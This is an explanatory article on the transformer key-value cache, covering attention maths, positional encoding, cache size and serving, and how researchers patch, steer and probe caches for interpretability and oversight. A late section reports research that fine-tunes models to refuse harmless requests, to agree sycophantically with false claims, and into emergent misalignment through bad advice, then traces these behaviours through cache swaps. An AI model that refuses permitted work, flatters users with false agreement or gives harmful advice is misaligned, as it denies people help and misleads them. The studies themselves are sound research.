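# The key-value cache as a place to intervene on and oversee language models

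## What the cache stores and how a model reads it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To write a reply, it predicts a token, appends it to the text and predicts again. Each prediction depends on all the text so far. To avoid reprocessing that text every time, each attention layer stores vectors called keys and values for every token already processed, and reads them when processing a new one. The keys and values across all layers and tokens make up the key-value cache, or KV cache.

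Engineers use the cache to save computation, but it also matters to people who study or supervise models. While a model generates text, a new token can draw on earlier ones only through the cache. Replacing an entry therefore changes the information that later tokens receive about the earlier text, and reading the entries gives an observer that same information. Researchers use both operations to trace a behaviour to its source, steer a model and monitor it. How far they succeed depends a good deal on how keys and values differ in function and on which entries depend on which tokens.

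### One token through an attention layer

The basic design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Qwen3-8B is a convenient modern example. It has 8 billion parameters and freely downloadable weights, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes its architecture.

The model first turns each token into a vector, which in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers. This running vector is the token's residual stream. Every layer has two parts, an attention step and a feed-forward network, and each part reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Before each part reads the vector, Qwen3 normalises it: it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned weight. (Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition instead.) Write xᵢ for the normalised vector of the token at position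 i. One attention head multiplies it by three learned matrices:

```
qᵢ = W_q xᵢ      kᵢ = W_k xᵢ      vᵢ = W_v xᵢ
```

These are the token's query, key and value. The head then compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to and including position i, and mixes their values accordingly. In the notation of Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the two steps are:

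```
aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d)      (t runs from 1 to i)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ                                  (j runs from 1 to i)
```

Here j is the position of a token the head reads from, qᵢ·kⱼ is the dot product of the query with that token's key, and d is the number of entries in a query or key (128 in Qwen3-8B). The weight aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token j gets, and oᵢ is the head's output. The first line is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of q and k were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push the softmax into regions where the model can barely learn.

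The layer runs many heads in parallel, joins their outputs end to end, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Nothing else in the model moves information between tokens. As Kwon and colleagues point out, the feed-forward network, the normalisation and the projections to queries, keys and values all work on one position at a time.

### A worked example with three tokens

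In a simplified example, a single head has a query that reads from three tokens. The scaled dot products are 2, 1 and 0, and each value is a single number instead of a vector.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1 | | 0.575 |

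The head's output is 0.575. Changing the third token's value from −1 to 1 without changing its key leaves the weights as they were and raises the output by 0.090 × 2, to 0.755. The effect of editing a value is always proportional to the size of the edit and to the weight the token already had, so even a large edit has little effect on a token that receives little attention.

Changing the third key affects every token's weight, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If the new key raises the third token's score from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, and the output falls to 0. The first token loses over a third of its weight although its own entry is unchanged. The effect of a key edit also depends on the query, so a later token with a different query could give the same edited key a high score or a very low one.

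### Prefill, decode and why old entries stay valid

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, fills the cache and produces the probabilities for the first new token. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes explainers on language models, illustrates this with the prompt "Time flies". Prefill stores keys and values for both words at every layer. If the model then picks "fast", the next call processes only that token. Each layer computes a query, key and value for "fast", appends the key and value to the cache, and uses the query to read from all three tokens. The layer can then discard the query, since no later token will use it.

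The stored entries for "Time" and "flies" remain correct because a token at position j reads only from positions 1 to j. In the first layer, its key and value depend on the token itself. That layer's output depends on positions 1 to j, so the key and value in the second layer do too, and the same holds for every later layer. Appending a token at position j+1 changes none of these inputs, so recomputing the old entries would return the same vectors. Sebastian Raschka checked this on a small, untrained model with 124 million parameters. The model generated the same 200 tokens with and without a cache, and it ran about five times faster with the cache on a desktop computer's processor.

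Even with this saving, each new query must read every key and value in the cache, so a long context slows every decoding step. Kwon and colleagues describe decoding as memory-bound, meaning that the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

Above the first layer, a token's cache entry reflects what the model has worked out about that token from the text before it. The word "bank" produces different vectors after a sentence about rivers than after a sentence about loans. If someone rewrites an early token but keeps the rest of the cache, the later entries are stale, meaning they still derive from the old text. Every key and value is a fixed function of the residual vector, so the cache could in principle be recomputed from the residual stream. During decoding, though, the model can access earlier tokens only through the cache.

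### Position: why keys rotate and values do not

On its own, the attention formula gives the same output whatever the order of the cached entries. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position vector to each token before the first layer, so that it affected the queries, keys and values. Most models in this field, including Qwen3, instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021).

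RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates pair r by the angle m·θᵣ, where θᵣ = 10000^(−2(r−1)/d). The first pairs turn quickly from one token to the next and the last ones very slowly. (Qwen Team raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 when training on long texts, which slows most of the rotations.) With Rₘ for the whole rotation at position m, the dot product of a query at m and a key at n becomes:

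```
(Rₘ q)·(Rₙ k) = q·(Rₙ₋ₘ k)
```

The two rotations partly cancel, so the tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance between them. The same query and key get the same score at positions 5 and 3 as at positions 105 and 103. Rotation also leaves a vector's length unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, so position affects the score only through the angle between query and key.

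The model doesn't rotate values because the head adds them up rather than taking their dot product with a query. A rotated value would enter the sum turned by its absolute position, with no second rotation to cancel the first. The formulas in *Translution* (2025) apply the rotary function to the queries and keys, but use the values unrotated in the weighted sum.

Implementations commonly store keys after applying the rotation that encodes position, so shifting a cache entry by s positions requires rotating its key by a further s steps. The value needs no such correction. After the shift, the contents of both vectors still come from the original context.

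### Shared heads and the size of the cache

In the original transformer, every query head had its own key head and value head. Storing the keys and values for every head takes a lot of memory, so designers looked for ways to share them. At the extreme, all query heads in a layer use one key head and one value head. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. They converted a large T5 model (an older Google language model) and compared the versions on seven summarisation, translation and question-answering datasets. With separate heads, the model scored 47.2 on average and took 1.51 seconds per sample. With a single shared pair, it scored 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds. With eight groups, it scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, close to the quality of separate heads and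 the speed of a single pair.

Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads read each stored key and value. An edit to the cache therefore cannot change what one of these four heads reads without changing it for the other three.

The size of the cache follows from a multiplication. The configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, gives 128 dimensions per head, and in the usual 16-bit format each number takes 2 bytes:

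```
36 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes
  = 147,456 bytes = 144 KiB per token
```

At 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up 4.5 GiB. Sebastian Raschka calculates that eight conversations of that length need 36 GiB, because a server can share one copy of the weights among all users but must normally keep a separate cache for each sequence. Without grouped-query attention, all these figures would be four times as large.

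Other designs differ widely. Kwon and colleagues worked out the figure for OPT-13B, an older model without shared heads, and Sebastian Raschka has done the same for many recent ones:

| Model | What the cache stores | KiB per token |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | Keys and values for every head in 40 layers | 800 |
| Qwen3-8B | Keys and values for 8 shared heads in 36 layers | 144 |
| DeepSeek V3 | One compressed vector and a small rotary key in each of 61 layers | 68.6 |
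| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | Keys and values in 12 of 48 layers | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Compressed entries, each covering 4 or 128 tokens (recent tokens kept separately) | about 9.6 |

The smaller caches are also harder to intervene on. DeepSeek V3 derives the values and most of each key from the same compressed vector, so changing that vector changes both. In DeepSeek V4-Pro, a compressed entry does not correspond to a single token. Methods that edit one token's key or value rely on the plainer layout of Qwen3-8B.

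### How a server stores and reuses the cache

Early serving systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest possible reply. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the reserved memory held actual entries. Their system, vLLM, uses paging, a technique from operating systems. It cuts the cache into blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, places the blocks wherever there is room, and keeps a table for each request that lists its blocks in order. With blocks of four tokens, a seven-token prompt takes two blocks and leaves one slot for the first generated token. The tables of several requests can point to the same block. If one of those requests has to write into a shared block, vLLM first makes a copy.

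Blocks also make it easy to reuse work between requests, such as when thousands of users send messages that begin with the same system prompt. Two requests that start with exactly the same tokens have the same entries for those tokens, because later text cannot affect them. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server finds these matches. It gives each full block a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so changing one token changes the hash of its block and every later block. If a new prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one and blocks hold four tokens, the server reuses two blocks, or 8 tokens, and computes the rest. The fingerprint also covers the identity of any adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises the model) and, if the operator chooses, a secret "salt" that restricts reuse to a group of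 trusted users. Reuse is exact only if the fingerprint covers everything that shaped the entries.

### Patching, steering and probing

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether an internal vector causes a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the residual vector of one token at one layer, with the saved one. The experimenter then measures how the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. A strong shift towards "Paris" means that the replaced vector carried information about the landmark. Cache patching works the same way but replaces stored keys and values.

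Swapping activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour, while swapping normal activations into an altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results can differ. If the model needs two components together, damaging either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but damaging only one does not break it. Both tests concern only the difference between the two prompts, so the Louvre swap cannot locate where the model represents that the sentence is in English.

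Steering aims to change a model's behaviour rather than explain it. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal space associated with a trait, such as politeness or refusal. A common way to compute one is to average the residual vectors over prompts that show the trait and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Activation steering adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually for every generated token. This also changes the keys and values cached for those tokens at later layers. Cache steering changes or adds cached vectors directly, which affects later tokens when they attend to those vectors.

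A probe reads a model's internal vectors without changing them. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of a vector's components with a threshold, trained on labelled examples to detect some property. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block and then delete the block's entries from the cache. The summary's own entries remained, and the model had computed them while the full block was still in the cache. Probes on these entries recovered information about the deleted block that the summary's text did not contain. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model might still ignore it, so Kontonis and colleagues also recomputed the summary's entries without the block in view. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell by 15 percentage points, so the model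 had been using more than the words of its summaries.

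## How patching the cache differs from patching the residual stream

A model computes its keys and values from the residual stream, so both kinds of patch work on the same underlying information. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested how literally this holds. They ran six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, saved the residual vector entering each layer, and recomputed the cached entries from it:

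```
key   = Rₚ W_k norm(h)
value =    W_v norm(h)
```

Here h is the residual vector of the token at position p, norm is the layer's normalisation and Rₚ is the rotation for that position. In every layer with ordinary full attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit, including in models with 4-bit weights.

This reconstruction needs one residual vector per token for every layer. Qasim and colleagues propose storing residual vectors instead of the cache, and report that for Gemma 3 4B this takes 5 KiB per token, against 136 KiB for keys and values. But the 5 KiB figure counts only one vector per token, while their test used a separate vector for each of the 34 layers. Storing all 34 would take 170 KiB, more than the cache itself. A single vector from the bottom layer is enough in principle, but only because it identifies the token, and the model would have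 to run every layer over the whole text again, as it would without a cache. A single vector from a middle layer is not enough, because it does not determine the keys and values of the layers below, which the model needs to generate the next token.

Because of rounding, a model can generate different text with a cache than without one. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens each way and got identical text from all six models. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two methods on three other models, generating up to 128 tokens in 16-bit arithmetic. The outputs diverged in all 31,500 pairs of runs. In a smaller test with 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed. The two methods add the same numbers in different orders, and at 16 bits the order affects the rounding.

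Chodavarapu and Xu also copied residual vectors from the cached run into the uncached one at the first decoding step. The outputs still diverged, so they concluded that the cause lies in the cache. A patch at one step is weak evidence for that, since the two runs keep rounding differently at every later step. The experiment does suggest a useful control for any cache patch, which is to first put a model's own cache back and check that the output stays the same.

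Even with exact arithmetic, patching the cache would not be equivalent to patching the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, the normalised residual vector has 4,096 numbers, while a token's key and value in one layer together have 2,048. Different residual vectors can therefore produce the same cache entry but different results in the rest of the layer. The two patches differ more in what they affect.

### What each patch changes

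Suppose an experimenter patches one token in the middle of a prompt, at layer 10 of a 36-layer model. A residual patch replaces the vector entering that layer. The model then recomputes the token's query, key, value, attention output and feed-forward output, and the difference carries through the remaining layers. A cache patch replaces the key and value stored for the token at layer 10. The model has already finished processing that token, so the patch acts only on tokens that read the entry afterwards.

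| What could change | Residual patch at layer 10 | Cache patch at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The token's own computation from layer 10 up | Changes | Stays the same |
| Its keys and values in layers 1–9 | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Its key and value in layer 10 | Both change | Only what the experimenter replaces |
| Its keys and values in layers 11–36 | Change | Stay the same |
| The next-token prediction made at this token | Changes | Stays the same |
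| What later tokens read from it | New entries in layers 10–36 | A new entry in layer 10, old ones elsewhere |

A residual patch has the same effect on later tokens as a coordinated set of cache patches. An experimenter could reproduce that effect by taking the token's entries for layers 10 to 36 from the patched run and inserting them into the cache before the model processes anything further. But a residual patch generally can't change only the layer-10 entry, because the entries at higher layers depend on the same residual vector.

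An edit made after prefill cannot affect the first new token, because prefill has already produced that token's probabilities. Experimenters get around this by holding back the end of the prompt, often the question, and processing it after the edit. Tokens after the patched position also keep any cache entries computed before the edit, which can undo much of its effect.

Both methods can patch a whole prompt at once. Qasim and colleagues gave a small model the question "What language is spoken in France?" and overwrote its residual vectors at one layer with those from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they chose, with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australian run, because the layers above compute their output from those vectors alone. But the swap fully determines only that one prediction, since the next token would still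 attend to the keys and values of the question about France in the layers below the patch. Replacing every earlier entry in every layer of the cache replaces everything a new token can access from the past, while the token's own identity and the model's weights stay the same.

### Editing keys, values or both

The three-token example from the previous section shows why it matters whether a patch replaces an entry's key or its value. The tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0, and values of 1, 0 and −1.

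| Edit to the first token | Weights | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.575 | |
| Value from 1 to 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.240 | +0.665 |
| Key edited so that the score falls from 2 to 0 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0 | −0.575 |
| Both | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.212 | −0.363 |

Raising the value by 1 raises the output by exactly the token's weight. Lowering the score moves attention to the other two tokens, and the first and third values then cancel. Making both edits lowers the output by 0.363, because the larger value now has a weight of only 0.212. If the two effects were independent, the output would rise by 0.090.

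For small edits, calculus gives the general rule. Write sⱼ for the token's score, aⱼ for its weight, vⱼ for its value and o for the output:

```
∂o/∂vⱼ = aⱼ              ∂o/∂sⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ − o)
```

The effect of editing a token's key depends on how far that token's value is from the attention head's current output. If the two are equal, a small change in the attention score does not change the output, however much attention the token receives. Replacing only the keys tests whether two runs differ in how later tokens distribute their attention. Replacing only the values tests whether the runs differ in the information those tokens receive. Replacing both tests the whole cache entry, but the effect is not the sum of the two separate effects.

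*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to study how models copy from earlier text. A model that has read "Anna Oslo" can complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo". To do so, attention from the second "Anna" must pick out the position of "Oslo", so the key there has to carry the information that "Anna" came just before. Cheng and colleagues disrupted that information in Qwen3.5-4B on 200 pairs of prompts, and the right answer's lead fell by 1.44 logits (a logit is a token's raw score before the softmax). Restoring the original key at that one position, in one attention layer, recovered 1.42 logits, or 98% of the loss. Restoring the value at that position, the query, or the keys at other positions recovered far less.

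Cheng and colleagues damaged the information that later tokens use to find "Oslo", and that information belongs in the key. If two runs differ in the city but not in the name, the difference is more likely to be in the value. The experiment therefore does not show that keys matter more than values in general.

### A borrowed cache in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

DeepSeek released V4-Flash in April 2026 and an update, Flash-0731, in July, with the same architecture and further training. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) had the old version process a long context, then passed its cache unchanged to the new version, which processed the question and answered it. This is a very large cache patch, and a provider might use it to avoid reprocessing long documents after an update.

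In the main test, the model was given a long list of token pairs and asked for the partner of a given token. At 4K tokens of context, the new model answered 90.1% of questions correctly with its own cache and 93.2% with the old model's. At 32K tokens, the figures were 25.5% and 31.3%. The old model was better at this task (55.7% at 32K), and its cache seems to have transferred some of that ability. Of the 192 questions at 32K, using the old model's cache corrected 24 wrong answers but also changed 13 of the 49 right answers to wrong ones.

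Reusing a cache sometimes lowered scores. An updated Qwen3 model's score at 32K tokens fell from 55.2% to 13.0% when it used its predecessor's cache. Flash-0731 was tested with a borrowed cache on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. It produced its first token about five times as fast on one set and twice as fast on the other, but its scores fell by 3 and 7 points, respectively. In one case, it correctly answered that a man's father died in Washington when it used its own cache, but answered St. Louis, a city linked to the son, when it used the borrowed one.

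The serving system, rather than the change of model, caused part of the loss on these questions. When Tao and colleagues restored the new model's own cache through the same system, only 84 of 100 answers in the second set stayed identical, and the score fell by 1.3 points. Their retrieval experiments on internal states used a different setup, where restoring the model's own cache reproduced its answers exactly.

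That setup allowed Tao and colleagues to ask how the borrowed cache changes the computation. They took 96 questions from 32 contexts of 4K tokens and looked at three of the model's 43 layers. Each layer's attention step has two inputs: the hidden states of the question tokens arriving from the layer below, and the layer's own cache of the context. Tao and colleagues replaced either or both with the versions from the reuse run, and measured how far the attention output moved from the new model's normal output. The figures are medians of the squared length of the difference, divided by the squared length of the normal output:

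| What was swapped (layers counted from 0) | Layer 27 | Layer 37 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the layer's own cache | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Only the hidden states arriving from below | 0.142 | 0.473 | 0.064 |
| Cache and hidden states together | 0.139 | 0.530 | 0.077 |

Swapping the cache at layer 37 moves the output's length by about 14%, while swapping the hidden state moves it by about 69%. Looking only at this layer could lead an experimenter to underestimate the cache. When Tao and colleagues put the new model's own cache back in all layers, the model reproduced its normal answer token for token on all 96 questions.

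Both results follow from the order of the computation. The question tokens attend to the old model's cache in each of the 37 layers below layer 37, and this changes their residual vectors each time. The hidden state arriving at layer 37 therefore contains the accumulated effect of the lower caches, while the local swap measures only what one more layer adds. Restoring the cache everywhere removes the cause of these changes, so the hidden states return to normal as well. With the same weights, question and cache, the model has to give the same answer, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the swap was complete.

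Partial repairs fit this account, though Tao and colleagues tried them on only four selected questions that the model got wrong because of the borrowed cache. Restoring the caches of layers 36 to 42 recovered one answer, and restoring those of layers 0 to 27 recovered two. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 36 to 42 recovered all four, because this also overrides what those layers would have computed from the altered hidden states.

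Patching attention outputs has a different limit, since it changes only the tokens it is applied to, whereas a cache patch stays in place until someone removes the entry. When Tao and colleagues restored attention outputs in every layer for the question tokens, all 96 answers began with the right token but only 90 matched to the end. The patch did not cover tokens generated after the question, which still read from the borrowed cache.

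### What a patching result shows

If a patch restores a behaviour, the inserted state is sufficient for it on the tested prompts. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), copying one residual vector at layer 26 from a trained model into its base model recovered 78% of the accuracy gained in training, on prompts where the base model accepted a suggested wrong answer and the trained model did not. This vector therefore carries most of what the base model lacks on those prompts, but the trained model may also depend on other layers, and training may not have changed layer 26 itself.

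The second point applies to every patch from a normal run into an altered one because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation from layer N reflects all the normal computation below it. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head performed one of the two steps. Similarly, a value copied from layer 30 of another run contains the results of the layers beneath it, so a successful patch there shows where the information is available but not where the model computed it.

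A patch that fails to break a behaviour is also hard to interpret, because models often have spare components that take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The cache can have a lot of this redundancy, since several tokens and many layers may hold the same fact.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. A common one is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, scaled so that 0 means the altered run and 1 the normal run:

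```
recovery = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_normal − LD_altered)
```

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logit difference over the probability of the right answer. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", for which earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. Two of these heads make the right answer less likely. When the altered prompt was created by swapping names, logit difference detected both heads and probability detected only one. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on where it started. Logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery, so it helps to check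 the two logits separately.

Accuracy is a poor measure when the model rarely knows the answer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) used KL divergence, which compares two complete probability distributions, because only 65 of its 21,919 factual prompts passed a check that the model knew the fact. Such distances do not require a right answer, but they cannot distinguish improvement from harm. Tao and colleagues used a related distance that runs from 0 to 100. At 32K tokens, it averaged 63 for the answers that the borrowed cache repaired and 66 for those it spoiled.

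The size of an internal change is an even less reliable guide to behaviour. Tao and colleagues compared the difference caused by the borrowed cache with random changes of the same size. At layer 37, the real difference moved the leading answer's margin by 0.69 logits on average, and the random changes moved it by 0.62 and 0.61, which is too close to tell apart. At layer 42, the real difference was much smaller relative to the normal output, but it moved the margin by 1.72 logits, about three times as much as the random changes did. Judged by size alone, layer 37 would have looked more important.

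A patch can also put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen for any natural range that isn't a box aligned with the axes. Pairing one run's key with another run's value mixes states in this way, and so does combining cache entries from two texts, even if each entry is natural by itself.

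Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the rest of the model ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. In the second case, the patch can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four models that were inactive on all the normal test prompts, ran about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream, and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", the successes that relied on a hidden pathway tended to look more natural than the others, and two standard distance measures applied to the vector at the patched position did worse than chance at identifying them.

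Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% for one method on one task. That method trains a search for an effective direction while excluding the direction known to carry the real signal, which makes the problem more likely. Copying a whole vector from a real run is probably safer than optimising one. However, their test can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range. They also did not patch caches, so the low rates may not hold for a cache that mixes two contexts.

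Patching results also depend on how the experimenter alters the prompt. Some studies add random noise to the token embeddings instead of swapping a word. Zhang and Nanda found that noise made the middle layers of GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important for recalling facts as word swaps did. In GPT-2 small, noise made an attention head that helps with a task appear to hinder it. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping in words of the same token length. Matching the length also helps with cache patches because every key keeps its position.

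### Models without an ordinary cache

An experimenter can find and replace a token's cache entry in ordinary attention layers, but many recent models also have layers where this is harder or impossible.

Linear-attention layers keep a running memory of fixed size instead of a list of entries. In a simple version from the controlled experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the memory at token t and the result for a query q are, apart from scaling:

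```
Mₜ = Σⱼ γ^(t−j) βⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ      (j runs over earlier tokens)

result = Mₜ q
```

The number γ, slightly below 1, makes old tokens fade, and βⱼ controls how strongly token j enters. Because there is no softmax, changing one token's key alters only that token's contribution. But the model stores only the sum, so an experimenter would need a token's original key and value to replace its share. Even then, this works only for the simple version. Models such as Qwen3.5 use a "delta rule", in which each write first subtracts what the memory already returns for the new key. Later writes then depend on earlier ones, so removing one token's share does not remove its effect on later writes.

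A hybrid model can therefore get information about earlier tokens from either the cache or its running memory. In small models trained by Cheng and colleagues, a strong running memory gave high recall even though little information about the preceding token reached the cached keys, because the models read the answer from the memory. If a cache patch has no effect in a hybrid, the information may have come through the running memory. Replacing everything the model carries forward from earlier tokens requires patching the running memories as well as the cache.

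Sliding-window layers do keep separate entries, but each token reads only the most recent ones, so patching an entry outside the window has no direct effect. The token may still get that entry's information from nearer entries that were computed before the patch. Each layer can carry information across W − 1 positions, where W is the window size, so L such layers can carry it across L(W − 1). With three layers and a window of four tokens, that is nine positions.

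Sliding windows were also the exception in Qasim and colleagues' reconstruction test. In the implementation they used, a key's rotation depends on its position in the window, not in the whole text. In the 29 sliding-window layers of Gemma 3 4B, the recomputed values were exact but the recomputed keys were not. Running the model from residual vectors without correcting for this cut its accuracy on a four-choice test from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is chance. The keys can still be reconstructed from each token's residual vector together with its position in the window.

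DeepSeek V3 uses latent attention, in which the key and value are both expanded from one compressed vector. A clean test of keys against values therefore has to intervene after that expansion. The redundancy argument should still apply, because the compressed vector also comes from the residual stream, but Qasim and colleagues left that test to future work.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash combines several of these complications. Its cache contains recent tokens in a sliding window, compressed entries that each cover several tokens, buffers for incomplete groups, and the state of an indexer that selects which compressed entries a query may read. Keys and values share the same vectors. Tao and colleagues had to transfer all of this for the new model to continue correctly. Because of the indexer, a patch can change which entries the model reads as well as what they contain. The indexer also makes the effect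 of a patch abrupt, since an entry it does not select contributes nothing. When Tao and colleagues gave the old model's cache to an earlier base version, the entries that version selected overlapped with its usual selection by 82% at 4K tokens and 55% at 32K. They measured this on a few questions chosen because the borrowed cache had fixed the answer.

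## Swapping caches to find where a behaviour comes from

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of examples until it answers every question in German. The training may have changed how the model processes the prompt, so that the cached entries for an English question already push it towards a German answer. Or it may have changed how the model picks each word while writing. The answers look the same either way. To tell which changed, an experimenter can have one model process the prompt and fill the cache, and another generate the answer from it.

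A fine-tuned model and its base model can each be run on the other's cache. Suppose only the fine-tuned model normally answers in German. If the base model answers in German when given the fine-tuned model's cache, that cache is sufficient for the behaviour. If the fine-tuned model stops answering in German when given the base model's cache, it relies on its own cache for the behaviour. Both caches are computed from the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from the fine-tuning.

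### Twelve fine-tuned behaviours

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran both swaps on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model separately for 12 tasks with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The base and fine-tuned models therefore share a tokenizer and a cache layout, and the entries need no conversion. The tasks fall into three groups:

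| Group | What the training teaches |
|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German; writing without capital letters; refusing harmless requests; reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final number |
| Dispositions | Agreeing with false claims (sycophancy); misalignment, through training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice |
| Capabilities | Turning shipping records into JSON in a house style; parsing sentences into trees of labels; writing Georgian words in phonetic symbols; doing the same for Hungarian |

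In the misalignment tasks, Loos and Eberle tested for emergent misalignment, a known side effect in which a model trained on bad advice in one field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

They also varied how much of the cache they swapped. At the lowest level, the source model supplies the entries for every prompt token except the last. The middle level adds the last prompt token. Both models process this token because it also yields the probabilities for the first word of the answer. The target model picks that word, and then the source model's entry for the last prompt token goes into the cache. At the highest level, the models do the same for every word of the answer. The target model always chooses the words, even when none of the stored entries are its own.

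Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, and Loos and Eberle sampled 20 completions per prompt, so each rate they report is based on 860 to 3,000 completions.

The conventions mostly transferred with the cache. Given the fine-tuned model's entries, the base model answered in German, refused harmless requests and reasoned step by step, though on Qwen2.5 writing in lowercase levelled off at about 48% of answers. Dispositions also transferred substantially, provided the swap included at least the whole prompt. After the medical-advice training, 7.2% of Qwen2.5's answers were misaligned, against 0% for the base model. At the highest swap level, the base model with the fine-tuned model's entries gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, two-thirds of the fine-tuned rate. The capabilities generally did not transfer, except for part of the phonetic transcription.

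The reverse swap gave a matching picture. With the base model's cache, the fine-tuned models mostly lost their conventions and dispositions but kept most of their capabilities. Loos and Eberle sort the results into four cases:

| | The fine-tuned model relies on its cache | It does not rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Its cache is sufficient for the base model** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
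| **Its cache is insufficient** | Misalignment on the Qwen models when the swap leaves out the last prompt token | JSON, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

In the top right cell, either the cache or the fine-tuned weights can produce the behaviour alone. In the bottom left cell, the model needs both. Most behaviours fall in the other two cells, where the results of the two swaps agree. The sorting is rough because the swaps changed several behaviours only partially.

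A plausible reason for the split is that the base model can already do what the conventions require. It can already write German, for example, and a prompt asking for German would get a similar result. Loos and Eberle suggest that for such behaviours LoRA may work like a learned form of steering, written into the prompt's cache entries. The parsing task is different because its 117 intent labels and 77 slot labels appear only in the training data. A cache can push the base model towards words it can already produce, but the base model never learned this labelling scheme.

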